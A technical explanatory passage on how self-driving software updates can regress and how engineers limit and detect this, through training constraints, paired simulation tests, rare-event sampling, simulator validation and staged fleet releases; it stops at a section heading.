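The bound can't guarantee any improvement if *α* is above about 0.005, or half a percentage point of probability. At ten decisions a second, *γ* = 0.99 gives most of the weight to roughly the next ten seconds. To look about 100 seconds ahead, engineers would need *γ* = 0.999, and *α* would have to stay below about 0.0005. Both limits assume the most favourable case, in which the new policy makes the best possible change in every situation.

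Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small. Their practical method instead raises the forecast as far as possible while keeping the change in the policy within a set limit. Limiting the change separately in every situation would also have been impractical, so they limited the average change. This gives up much of the protection for rare situations. If one situation in 10,000 involves a child running into the road, the policy could change completely there and add only 0.0001 to the average change in action probabilities.

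Later papers, including *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), derived worst-case bounds for this averaged limit. The bounds cap how far performance could fall but don't guarantee that it will rise. The 2017 paper adds that updates within the limit usually improve performance, as Schulman and colleagues found with simulated robots and Atari games.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler successor, stops encouraging a change once an action has become more or less likely by a set ratio. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that this is not a formal limit, because a step can carry the policy arbitrarily far past the ratio. The paper also notes that PPO has a different theoretical justification, with its own improvement guarantees. Some new methods still start from the 2015 bound, such as one for language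 models in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026).

A distance penalty can make a bad update less likely, but engineers would still have to test each new version by driving it, even if every step were tiny. The proof assumes that they know every advantage exactly, but they estimate advantages from a limited number of drives. It also concerns the average reward, which can rise while crashes become more frequent. And if the policy trains in a simulator, the guarantee applies only to the simulated roads.

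### Penalising new errors where the old version was right

A plain distance penalty holds the new version close to the old one even where the old one was wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, addressed this for networks that classify images. They call an image a negative flip if the old network classified it correctly and the new one does not. Their method, focal distillation, adds a second term to the usual loss. For each training image, the term is

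λ × (*a* + *b* if the old network was right) × distance between the two networks' outputs

The weight *a* applies to every image, and *b* applies only to images the old network got right. Setting *a* to zero would leave the new network free to differ from the old one wherever the old one was wrong.

Yan and colleagues trained the same kind of network twice on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The error rates were almost the same, at 30.24 per cent for the old network and 30.29 per cent for the new one, yet 6.44 per cent of the test images were negative flips. Focal distillation cut these to 2.35 per cent, while the error rate rose slightly to 30.47 per cent. Giving more weight to images that the old network had classified correctly reduced negative flips only to 5.72 per cent. On a second dataset, of plants and animals, the same weighting raised them from 7.77 to 11.07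 per cent.

Combining the outputs of many networks worked even better, leaving 1.70 per cent negative flips, but the combination had 187 million weights instead of 12 million. A car might not have the computing power to run it. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found that averaging the weights of several new models reduced negative flips just as well, without extra computation when the model runs. Engineers do have to train every model in the average.

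Focal distillation helps less when the new version also has to learn new categories. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ImageNet. Ordinary retraining produced 9.15 per cent negative flips, and two versions of focal distillation still produced 7.55 and 8.09 per cent. The paper's own method learns from both the old model and one trained afresh on all the categories, and adjusts the loss so that the new categories don't crowd out the old ones. It reduced negative flips to about 6 per cent.

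To use this approach for driving, engineers would first have to decide what counts as correct, since most scenes have several acceptable paths. They could count the old policy as correct in a scene if it got through a closed-loop simulation without a collision or a near miss, and then penalise the new policy for departing from the old path in that scene. This would require simulating the old policy on many training scenes. It could also preserve paths that were safe only because the simulated traffic happened to leave room.

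### Keeping the old policy as a fallback

Engineers can keep the old policy in the car instead of trying to prevent every regression in training. *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach because more training data does not always make a reinforcement learning policy better. The system keeps a default driving policy and uses the learned one only where a worst-case estimate gives high confidence that it will do better. It learns from data collected during driving and needs no long training phase beforehand.

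Cao and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, and demonstrated it on that vehicle at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing. They report that it matched or outperformed the default policy at every stage of learning. They say more training is guaranteed to improve or maintain performance.

A simplified rule of this kind shows what such a guarantee depends on. Suppose that in 20 recorded merges, the learned policy earned on average 0.4 more reward than the default, with a typical scatter of 1.5. The lower end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval is then

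0.4 − 1.645 × 1.5/√20 ≈ −0.15

This is below zero, so the default policy stays in control. If the average is still 0.4 after 100 merges, the lower end rises to about +0.15, and the learned policy takes over.

But if the learned policy also crashes in one merge out of 10,000, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of the 100 recorded merges included a crash, so the rule would probably hand over control without any evidence of the danger. The calculation also assumes that future traffic will resemble the recorded traffic and that the reward measures what matters. Even if both assumptions hold, across 1,000 kinds of situation in which the learned policy was no better than the default, a 95 per cent rule could wrongly select it in about 50.

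Liu and colleagues combine a similar fallback with several of the other methods. Their system, R2SE, refines a driving network on cases it finds hard:

1. Engineers train a general policy by imitation.
2. Software scores how difficult each training clip is for this policy, mainly by how badly the policy drives, and selects the hardest 1 per cent.
3. The general policy's weights stay frozen while several adapters learn from the hard clips by reinforcement learning. The training also includes randomly chosen ordinary clips and keeps the imitation loss.
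4. In the car, the system compares the adapters' outputs. If they disagree unusually strongly, the general policy drives. Otherwise, the system uses the adapters' average.

On NAVSIM, reinforcement learning without the imitation loss raised the score only from 87.0 to 87.9, because the car collided less but also made less progress. Adding the imitation loss brought the score to 89.7, and adding the fallback brought it to 91.6. The gain depended on how readily the system switched between the policies, and the most extreme settings scored 90.1 and 90.3.

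Liu and colleagues also measured forgetting, the share of test scenes in which the score fell after refinement. R2SE reduced forgetting by 41 per cent compared with reinforcement learning that changed all the weights, but did not eliminate it. On the Bench2Drive benchmark in the CARLA simulator, R2SE raised the overall success rate from 67.3 to 69.5 per cent, but success at merging fell from 58.8 to 53.3 per cent.

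The results were more worrying for an older network, VAD. In difficult scenarios involving accidents or aggressive drivers, the refined version completed an average of 85 per cent of the route, up from 58 per cent. But it committed so many more infractions that its driving score fell from 44.0 to 41.2.

The NAVSIM result has another weakness, because R2SE used the same score to select hard cases, reward the adapters and evaluate the finished system. Training could raise that score without improving anything the score doesn't measure. The fallback also reacts only when the adapters disagree, so if they all make the same mistake, they will keep control.

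### Hazards that ordinary training does not teach

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, tested how networks react to an obstacle that is suddenly close ahead, a skill that benchmark scores can easily miss. They inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving scenes, at the spot where the recorded car would have been 0.5 to 2 seconds later. They compared the path a network planned for the edited scene with its path for the original, so any difference came from the inserted object.

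Theodoridis and colleagues found that seeing an obstacle improved the ReCogDrive network's planned paths less as its training progressed. Over three stages, the last of which was reinforcement learning, the network's NAVSIM score rose from 84.1 to 86.5 to 90.8. For each stage, they calculated how much more often the planned path was safe when the network could see the obstacle than when it could not. With a stationary car 2 seconds ahead and speeds below 20 kilometres an hour, this gain shrank from 10.4 percentage points to 4.9 and then 3.3. With a standing pedestrian, it shrank from 5.0 to 1.4 to 0.6. The part of the network that produces the path also changed between the first two stages, so the data may not explain all of the largest drop. A second network, SimWAM, showed the same pattern between its imitation and reinforcement learning stages.

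Adding hazardous scenes to the reinforcement learning may not help. ReCogDrive uses GRPO, a method that samples a group of paths for each scene and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If every path in the group earns the same reward, none is above average and the network learns nothing from that scene.

Theodoridis and colleagues checked how often this would happen in 300 hazardous scenes, 100 for each type of obstacle. They used the version of ReCogDrive from which its reinforcement learning starts. Even with 32 paths per scene, four times the usual number, the paths differed in reward in only 26.3 per cent of scenes. Training would have made a safe path more likely in only four scenes (1.3 per cent). None of the 100 scenes with stationary cars gave any learning signal.

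The reward caused the gap between the two percentages. It often favoured planned paths that ran into the pedestrian, because in its simulation of the car's motion, the car avoided the pedestrian or only grazed them from the side. Training on these scenes could therefore have reinforced unsafe plans.

The researchers instead constructed paths that showed the network how to brake. A car at speed *v* needs a constant deceleration of *v*²/(2*d*) to stop within a distance *d*. The researchers set the stopping point 1 metre before the obstacle and capped the deceleration at 8 metres per second squared. A car at 20 kilometres an hour with an obstacle 2 seconds ahead needs to decelerate at only about 1.5 metres per second squared, so many of these scenes did not require an emergency stop.

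They fine-tuned the imitation-trained version of ReCogDrive on equal numbers of three kinds of scene: hazardous scenes, to teach it to brake; scenes with the same objects beside the path, to teach it not to brake for every inserted object; and unedited scenes, as replay to preserve its normal driving. The fine-tuning took only 276 gradient steps and changed only the part of the network that produces the path.

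Seeing the obstacle now made the planned path safe 41.4 percentage points more often, up from 0.5. The NAVSIM score fell only from 86.2 to 86.0, mainly because the car made slightly less progress. The network also learned to brake for animals, which were not among the training obstacles, although the gain was smaller, at 28.1 points.

A further test used unedited camera images of a nearly stationary vehicle ahead and changed only the speed and past motion reported to the network. The share of safe paths rose from 6.8 to 54.2 per cent. In a quarter of these cases, the car was too close to stop even if it braked at 8 metres per second squared, so braking alone could have made at most 75 per cent of the paths safe. All of these tests were open-loop and judged only a single four-second plan, so they do not show whether a car that keeps replanning would brake in time.

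## Comparing the new version with the old one in simulation

None of these training methods rules out regressions, so engineers have to find the remaining ones before a new version reaches a car. Simulation suits this task because both versions can face exactly the same situation, whereas no two drives on a real road are alike. A comparison has five steps:

1. Engineers choose a few candidate checkpoints, using scores on held-back recordings to discard the obviously bad ones.
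2. They replay recorded drives to each candidate and to the old version, and flag clips where the planned paths differ most.
3. They run both versions through closed-loop scenarios in which other traffic reacts, with the same starting positions and random seeds.
4. They search for further scenarios that make either version fail.
5. They inspect every scenario that the old version passed and the new one failed.

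Engineers should not use the scenarios for the final comparison to choose the candidate. If they test 20 checkpoints that are all exactly as good as the old version, and the comparisons are independent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will look significantly better at the usual 5 per cent level. That checkpoint would probably not look significantly better on a fresh set of scenarios.

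### What each kind of simulation leaves out

| Kind of test | What responds to the car | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-loop replay | Nothing | Errors that build up, and other drivers' reactions |
| Closed loop with recorded traffic | The car's own position and view | Drivers who would have braked, given way or sped up |
| Closed loop with reactive traffic | The car's position and view, and the other road users | Any behaviour that the traffic model lacks |
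| Search for failures | Other road users, who may try to cause a crash | How often such a crash would happen on a road |

Many closed-loop simulators also give the driving software the exact position of every object, so they test its decisions but not its ability to recognise a cyclist in the rain.

Open-loop replay takes by far the least computing of any test. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* reports that closed-loop evaluation in CARLA takes hours for each network, while open-loop evaluation is orders of magnitude faster. Engineers would save a great deal of computing if open-loop scores reliably showed which version drives better.

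The distance between the planned and the recorded path does not reliably predict how well a network drives in closed-loop simulation. The same paper collected published results for seven driving networks and reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between this error and the closed-loop driving score, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with a higher score. (The seven pairs of figures in the paper actually give about −0.14, an even weaker link.) The network with the smallest error, UniAD, had the second-lowest driving score. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a comparison of five networks, UniAD drove best, while VAD had the smallest path error. The network with the largest error did drive worst.

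NAVSIM's score works better because it judges a path by its likely consequences. It is

no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

where each term is a mark between 0 and 1. Across eight networks, its rank correlation with the closed-loop driving score was 0.90, although one or two more networks could change that figure considerably. There were also exceptions. SafeDrive had the best marks of the eight for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and came third on NAVSIM but only fifth in closed loop. The paper blames penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because the driving scores in this comparison come from a protocol that reports slow driving separately.

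Even a score that ranks networks well can hide a dangerous regression. For example, an old version scores 91.7 out of 100 if it never collides, keeps safe gaps, drives comfortably and gets 0.8 for progress. If a new version raises progress to 0.9, it scores 95.8 in every scene without a collision. It could collide in 43 of every 1,000 scenes and still have a slightly higher average than the old one.

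All these results compare networks of different designs, whereas engineers choosing a release often compare checkpoints of one design. *iPad* (2025), which introduced a driving network of that name, tested 20 checkpoints picked at random after the tenth epoch. Checkpoints with higher overall open-loop scores and progress marks tended to drive better in closed-loop tests, but those with higher marks for avoiding collisions on recordings tended to drive worse. *iPad* suggests this is because recorded traffic doesn't react to the car. Checkpoints with higher comfort marks also tended to drive worse, probably because the closed-loop benchmark has many hazards that require hard braking. The network had already stabilised by the tenth epoch, so the checkpoints may have differed so little that chance affected the results.

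Some evidence supports open-loop testing. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* cites work at Waymo in which, within one family of networks, open-loop loss and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as data and computing power grew. This helps a company decide how large a network to train, but it helps less in choosing between two neighbouring checkpoints, whose losses are almost equal.

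*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, adds that open-loop scores often penalise a good path because the human driver chose a different one. Closed-loop results are also flawed because they depend on chance events and on the software that turns a path into steering and braking. The survey recommends combining at least one test on real recordings with one in which the traffic reacts.

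### Fifty failures fixed and thirty new ones

Suppose both versions drive the same 10,000 scenarios. The old version fails 100 of them and the new one fails 80.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version passes | 9,870 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 50 | 50 |

The two versions had the same result in 9,920 scenarios, which therefore give no indication of which is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 80 would be as likely to be a fix as a regression, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for results of this kind, measures how far the split is from even:

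(50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 5

Chance alone would produce a value this large with a probability of about 0.025, so the new version is probably better on average in scenarios like these. If engineers ignored the pairing and treated the 100 and 80 failures as results from two unrelated sets of scenarios, the probability would be about 0.13, and they could not rule out luck.

The test assumes that the 80 scenarios are independent. If they were 16 groups of five near-identical variations, and the scenarios in each group changed together, there would be only 10 fixes and 6 regressions. The statistic would drop to 1 and the probability would rise to about 0.32.

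Randomness in the simulator can also produce apparent regressions. If two identical versions each have a 50% chance of failing each of 200 scenarios, comparing them would show about 50 fixes and 50 regressions. Engineers can measure this effect by comparing the old version with itself, and they can rerun each scenario whose result changed many times to see whether the change is real.

Even if the improvement is genuine, the company may still have to reject the new version if the new failures are serious enough to outweigh it. Imagine that the new version handles 50 merges more smoothly, and that 24 of its 30 new failures are minor, such as stopping too far from the kerb. In the other six, the car drives past a stopped school bus while children are getting off. The old version passed all 40 school-bus scenarios in the set. If the fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses a day and the scenarios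 are typical, the new version would drive past about 150 of them.

McNemar's test can't detect this problem because it gives every scenario the same weight. The harm from a failure depends on how often the situation occurs on the road, how likely the car is to fail in it and how badly people could be hurt. Engineers can estimate these three factors for each kind of failure, but the estimates are least reliable for rare and serious ones. A safer rule, set before the comparison, is to reject any version with a repeatable new failure that could seriously injure someone, whatever its average result.

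Strong evidence that a new version is better on average often comes with many regressions. The *DriveAnchor* planner's 969 fixes and 754 regressions give a test statistic of about 27. Chance alone would produce a value that large less than once in a million comparisons, but engineers would still have 754 failures to inspect.

*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) shows that counting only the fixes can be misleading. It compares two ways of repairing a driving policy on 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving. The original policy collided or left the drivable area in 244 of them.

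| Repair method | Fixed, of 244 failures | Broken, of 1,464 passes | Failures afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning on all weights | 111 | 593 | 726 |
| Correction that switches on when needed | 117 | 13 | 140 |

The two methods fixed almost the same number of failures, but one left the car with three times as many failures as before. That method trained only on scenarios where the original policy drove unsafely, so replaying ordinary scenes might have prevented many of the 593 regressions.

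The other method freezes the original policy and adds a small network that adjusts its path. A first estimate, between 0 and 1, indicates whether the original policy can keep the car safe from now on. A second indicates whether the car can still get back to a situation the original policy can handle. The correction switches on when the first estimate is below 0.3 and the second is at least 0.1, and switches off once the first exceeds 0.9. In scenarios the original policy had passed, the correction was active only 1.19 per cent of the time. Guan and Li report a 48 per cent reduction in safety incidents, but this counts only the fixes, and the reduction is 43 per cent when the 13 new failures are included.

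Engineers also need to inspect the fixes. In one repaired scenario, the self-driving car approaches a red light as another vehicle enters its path from the side. The original policy keeps slowing down and collides. The corrected policy speeds up from 7.3 to 8.2 metres per second and gets past with 53 centimetres to spare. The definition of failure included only collisions and leaving the drivable area, so a car could run a red light and still count as a success. The other vehicle followed its recorded path, whereas a real driver might have braked or accelerated when the car sped up.

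### No failures in 3,000 runs

A version that never fails still leaves engineers uncertain about its true failure rate. If the rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 3,000 runs, this chance falls to 5 per cent when

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001

If the new version completes 3,000 simulated runs without a failure, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in less than 0.1 per cent of such runs. In general, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean runs is about 3/*n* at that confidence level.

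A failure rate of 0.1 per cent per run can still mean frequent failures per mile, because simulated runs are short. If each lasts 20 seconds at 30 miles an hour, 3,000 runs cover only 500 miles. A result with no failures is therefore compatible with a failure about every 170 miles of similar driving.

The runs must also be independent. Engineers could reach 3,000 runs by making 100 variations of each of 30 scenes. If the variations of a scene nearly always have the same result, the test contains only about 30 independent runs, and the limit rises from 0.1 to about 9.5 per cent.

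*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the crash rate of average American drivers as around 1.9 per million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car crashes less often than that, engineers would need about 1.6 million simulated miles without a crash, or 9.5 million of the 20-second runs. They would need even more miles to measure the difference between two good versions, because the comparison depends on counting crashes.

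### Generating rare dangers

Nearly all ordinary driving is uneventful, so most of those runs would reveal little. Feng and colleagues trained simulated cars to create danger more often, then corrected the crash count to allow for it. The correction is called importance sampling. Suppose a driver in ordinary traffic cuts in sharply at one opportunity in 10,000, and the simulated driver does so at one in 100. A crash that follows from the cut-in then counts as only a hundredth of a crash. Over a whole run,

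weight of a crash = probability of the other cars' manoeuvres in ordinary traffic / their probability in the test

The sum of these weights, divided by the number of runs, estimates the crash rate in ordinary traffic.

In each situation, the software identifies the car best placed to cause a crash and the manoeuvre most likely to cause one. A neural network sets the probability that the car makes this manoeuvre. The other cars follow a model of ordinary traffic based on large datasets of human driving.

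Crashes are so rare that this network was hard to train. Feng and colleagues discarded the moments when other cars' actions could make little difference to safety, and linked the remaining ones together. In an experiment where the network tried to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, but it made no progress when trained on all the data.

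The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometres per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
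| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

Estimating a crash rate this precisely, at 90 per cent confidence, takes about 30 crashes in ordinary traffic. On the two-lane highway, one test in 6.3 million ended in a crash, so 30 crashes require about 190 million tests. With the trained traffic, about one test in 310 ended in a crash. After weighting, the crash rates in the two kinds of traffic agreed within the precision of the experiment, both overall and for different types of crash.

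The claimed speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times covers two different kinds of experiment. The highest figures come from a real Lincoln car that drove on test tracks among simulated vehicles. The researchers used a simpler model of ordinary traffic in these tests to keep their number manageable. The Lincoln also received the other vehicles' positions by radio instead of detecting them with its own sensors, so the tests did not cover mistakes in perception. For full simulation with the detailed traffic model, one or two thousand times is a better estimate of the speed-up.

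Training the traffic can also make the tested car look safer than it is. If the network learns only from runs it generates itself, it can reduce apparent uncertainty by avoiding crashes that are hard to estimate. When Feng and colleagues tried this, the estimated crash rate was too low. They solved the problem by generating the training runs with a fixed rule that made the chosen car perform its dangerous manoeuvre 1 per cent of the time.

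Weighting can't make up for crashes that the simulator never produces. Feng and colleagues varied the movements of vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather or roadworks, and their tests did not focus on pedestrians or cyclists. These omissions seem to matter in real crashes. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Performance in Mixed Traffic* (Mahdinia, Griswold and Erz, 2026) analysed American crash reports and found that the unusual cases more often involved people outside vehicles, road anomalies and odd behaviour by the other party.

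When engineers compare two versions in trained traffic, the traffic must not be biased towards the weaknesses of one of them. Feng and colleagues tested a second driving model in traffic trained against the first and still got an accurate estimate about 1,000 times faster. But if engineers use a simple search for failures and run it only against the old version, the new version can't do worse on the scenarios it finds and will almost certainly look better, even if it has just as many failures elsewhere. They should search for failures of both versions and test both on every scenario they find.

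Someone also has to judge whether a driver could have avoided the crash. In one scenario that Feng and colleagues generated, three cars surrounded the self-driving car and together caused a collision. Failing such a scenario may not be a good reason to reject a new version.

Dangerous scenarios can also improve the car's training. Henry Liu, one of Feng's co-authors, directs Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility. In University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), which announces a paper in *Nature Communications*, he describes a "seesaw problem" much like the "whack-a-mole problem" that Elluswamy described at Tesla. His team found that training on both crashes and near misses worked better than training on crashes alone. Near misses show how a car got through a dangerous situation, and in simulated tests they were a thousand times more common than crashes.

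The announcement reports a 90 per cent improvement in the vehicle's safety performance in tests at Mcity. It does not give the crash rates or the measure of safety behind this figure. Even with a large average improvement, the new version could still crash in situations the old one handled safely. If crashes fell from 100 to 10, for example, the new version might have avoided 95 of the old crashes and added 5 new ones.

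Engineers can compare versions much faster by counting near misses, because they are far more common than crashes. But they first have to check that versions with more near misses also crash more. A cautious version might have 2,000 near misses and one crash, while a version that reacts late has 1,000 near misses and two crashes over the same distance. Counting only near misses would favour the second version, even though it crashes twice as often.

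### Checking the simulator against real drives

These comparisons depend on the simulator matching real driving closely enough. Engineers can begin by checking its parts separately. To check the car's physics, they feed recorded steering and braking commands into the simulator and compare the simulated car's movement with the real car's. Small errors in the physics can change whether the simulated car crashes. A car travelling at 20 metres per second stops in 28.6 metres if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, but needs 33.3 metres if it brakes at 6.

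Engineers can check simulated camera images by recreating a recorded drive in the simulator and running the same network on the real and simulated images. Suppose the network's planned paths differ by 10 centimetres on average between the real and simulated images, while the old and new versions' paths differ by only 2 centimetres. Engineers could then easily draw the wrong conclusion from the simulation about which version steers closer to cyclists.

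Simulated traffic is harder to check because a driver could reasonably respond to the same situation in several ways. Some simulators are also unsuitable without changes. Feng and colleagues had to replace the standard driver models in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, because its designers had made them incapable of crashing. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) warns that overestimating how often other people behave dangerously can make a car too cautious, while underestimating it can lead to unexpected failures.

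*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* compares police records with crashes simulated by NeuralNDE, a learned model of traffic. At one roundabout, NeuralNDE produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, against 1.21 in reality. It also reproduced the mix of crash types and severities in police reports from 2016 to 2020. The mix matters because a simulator could match the overall crash rate with too many rear-end crashes and too few side impacts. Engineers would then probably overestimate the safety gain from a new version that avoids rear-end crashes.

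This agreement is impressive, but it covers one roundabout and mostly concerns how human drivers behave towards each other. They may treat a self-driving car differently. Engineers can test reactions more directly by starting many simulated runs from the opening seconds of real encounters and comparing the simulated outcomes with the real ones. If real drivers let a merging car in 70 per cent of the time and simulated drivers do so 95 per cent of the time, a version that pushes in will do better in simulation than on the road.

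The newest learned simulators, which generate what the car's sensors would detect, are harder to validate because they can produce scenes that hardly anyone has recorded. Waymo can compare a generated motorway with thousands of real ones, but there are few recordings of real drives past an elephant like the one in its Genie 3 worlds. Engineers can still check whether the generated camera and lidar data agree with each other and whether the animal moves plausibly. If the car fails such a scene, the failure is worth investigating, but a pass is weaker evidence because a real elephant might look different to the car's sensors. The same applies to the video worlds that Tesla generates for testing.

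Finally, engineers can check whether the simulator would have predicted past results. If the company has released five versions with clearly different safety records, the simulator should rank them correctly by safety, which would happen by chance only once in 120 attempts. It should also reproduce known failures. Before concluding from a simulation that the new version would have avoided a past crash, engineers should confirm that the old version crashes in the same simulation.

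An imperfect simulator can still be useful for comparing two versions. If it makes both brake slightly late, it may exaggerate the number of crashes but still show which version is better. Errors are dangerous when they help one version more than the other. For example, a simulated wet road with too much grip would favour the version that follows other cars more closely.

### When the car learns the simulator's mistakes

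Reinforcement learning can train a policy to rely on such an error. Suppose the simulated brakes can slow the car at 7 metres per second squared, but the real ones only at 6. An early checkpoint, travelling at 20 metres per second, starts to brake 45 metres before a stationary queue. Later in training, the policy learns to wait until 30 metres, because arriving a little sooner earns more reward. It stops with 1.4 metres to spare in the simulator, but on a real road it would hit the queue at about 23 kilometres an hour.

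Testing in the same simulator would not reveal this. The later checkpoint could pass 10,000 simulated approaches to a queue, and engineers would calculate a failure rate below 0.03 per cent, even though it would fail every approach at that speed on the road. A paired comparison would not help either, because both versions would pass and the later one would look better for making faster progress. More training in a flawed simulator gives a policy more opportunity to exploit the flaws, so this kind of error tends to favour the new version.

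Research systems have already learned, or come close to learning, from mistakes of this kind. In Theodoridis and colleagues' tests, the reward often favoured paths that ran through a pedestrian, because the simulated car strayed from the path and missed the pedestrian. Distelzweig and colleagues' self-play policy did much worse among recorded human drivers than among cars driven by a policy like its own, though overfitting may explain only part of that gap. Feng's results don't settle the matter, because the Lincoln ran conventional planning software that had not learned to drive in the test simulator.

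The objection is weaker for a policy that learned only from recordings of human driving, because it has had no chance to learn what the simulator rewards. But engineers can introduce the same problem if they reuse the same scenarios for release after release and keep adjusting the training until the new version passes, because this gradually fits the policy to those scenarios. Adding scenarios from recent drives for each comparison, and keeping some hidden from the training team, slows this down.

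Engineers can also vary the simulator's properties during testing. If they draw the braking strength evenly from the range of 5 to 8 metres per second squared, the checkpoint that brakes at 30 metres hits the queue in about 56 per cent of runs, while the one that brakes at 45 metres always stops in time. This exposes only errors in the properties that engineers think to vary. A second simulator, built by different people and never used for training, may expose others. If a version passes a scenario in one simulator and fails it in the other, engineers can recreate the scene on a closed track with a dummy pedestrian or a foam car to find out which simulator was right.

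## Releasing a new version in stages

A new version that passes every simulated test can still fail on a real road, so companies release it in steps. Each step exposes more people to its mistakes and gives engineers evidence they could not have collected earlier. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes this process as routine at Waymo, which must separately decide that each new version, including an ordinary software upgrade, is ready for particular roads, vehicles and uses.

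### From the test track to the whole fleet

Companies combine the stages differently. The conditions in the table are a reasonable minimum rather than any company's rule.

| Stage | Question | Condition for moving on | Blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed course | Does the real car behave as the simulator predicted? | Track results match the simulated ones | Situations that nobody staged |
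| Shadow mode | Where would the new version choose differently? | Engineers can explain every serious disagreement | The consequences of the new version's own actions |
| Safety driver | How does the new version drive in real traffic? | No takeover that prevented a serious crash | Rare failures, and lapses in the driver's attention |
| Small share of the fleet | Does it do as well in service as the tests predicted? | Incidents stay below a limit set in advance | Events too rare for the miles driven |
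| Restricted operating domain | Does it still do well on harder roads and in worse weather? | A good record in each condition before the next one | Conditions still outside the domain |
| Whole fleet | Do severe crashes occur as rarely as predicted? | None, as monitoring continues until the next version | Dangers that appear only after someone has met them |

On a closed course, engineers can check the simulator as well as the car. Waymo uses its track to confirm, for example, that the real car brakes as hard as the simulated one. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes comparing simulated and track results from the same software before every start of driverless operation. Track tests also reveal timing faults. If a larger network takes 0.1 seconds longer to plan, a car at 20 metres per second travels another 2 metres before it reacts. After sixty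 clean runs of one manoeuvre, which take perhaps ten hours, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the car fails at it less than 5 per cent of the time, which rules out little beyond a gross fault.

In shadow mode, the new version runs in a car without controlling it, and engineers compare its choices with what the car did. Like an open-loop test, this never lets the new version's errors build up. Suppose the new version has learned to brake half a second too late for a queue of traffic. The old version, which is driving, brakes first, so the new one soon receives images from a car that is already slowing, and its plans match the old version's again. The log shows only half a second of disagreement, even if braking that late could have caused a crash.

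Engineers can collect shadow miles quickly if the cars have enough computing power to run both versions. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a certain kind of disagreement occurs less than once in 100,000 miles, they need 300,000 miles without one. A thousand cars that each drive 150 miles a day cover this in two days. Webb and colleagues describe a related method, simulating a new version on the logs of old drives. This needs no cars, but Webb and colleagues don't believe that simulation alone, or real driving alone, can support a confident decision.

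The new version first controls the car with a safety driver aboard. When the driver takes over, engineers can't see what would have happened otherwise, so Waymo simulates it. The simulation starts at the moment the driver took control, continues as if nobody had intervened, and models how other people would have reacted. Engineers then estimate how severe any collision would have been. Webb and colleagues consider this method highly credible because the rest of the drive is real, but they acknowledge considerable uncertainty about how people, particularly pedestrians, would have reacted.

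These drives also cover too few miles to show on their own that a new version is safe. If a version drives 100,000 miles with a safety driver and one takeover prevents a collision, the true rate could still be as high as one collision in 21,000 miles, at 95 per cent confidence. American drivers have about one crash in every 526,000 miles, according to the figure Feng and colleagues used. Engineers therefore have to combine these drives with other evidence before they remove the safety driver.

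*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) treats the release plan as a way to control risk. When Waymo approves a version, it also decides how quickly to send it to the fleet, how many miles the fleet may drive and how to divide those miles among cities. A mileage cap limits the harm even if the version is more dangerous than tests indicated. If the highest rate engineers can't rule out is one serious injury per 2 million miles, a cap of 200,000 miles keeps the expected number of serious injuries at or below 0.1.

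If the first cars to get the new version all work from one depot in daylight, the version will look better than it is. Engineers can avoid this by choosing the cars at random and comparing them with cars in the same city that still run the old version. This takes more miles than comparing the new version with a fixed limit, because chance affects the counts for both groups.

Restricting the operating domain keeps the new version away from the conditions where engineers trust it least. Waymo can leave denser fog out of a release, for example, according to Favarò and colleagues. They also note that two cities may get different amounts of rain even if the domain includes the same kinds of rain in both. Engineers can also limit speed, since a car at 65 miles an hour has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25.

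A good record in easy conditions is weak evidence that a new version is safe in hard ones. If the new version has driven a million miles without trouble, but only 1 per cent of them in fog, it has driven just 10,000 miles in fog. It could still fail as often as once in every 3,300 such miles.

Once the whole fleet has the new version, every car is likely to make the same mistake in the same situation. Waymo has engineers on call day and night to restrict some or all of its cars if needed. To undo a bad update, a company also needs the old weights, the software that ran with them and a tested way to restore both.

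### How Waymo approves a release

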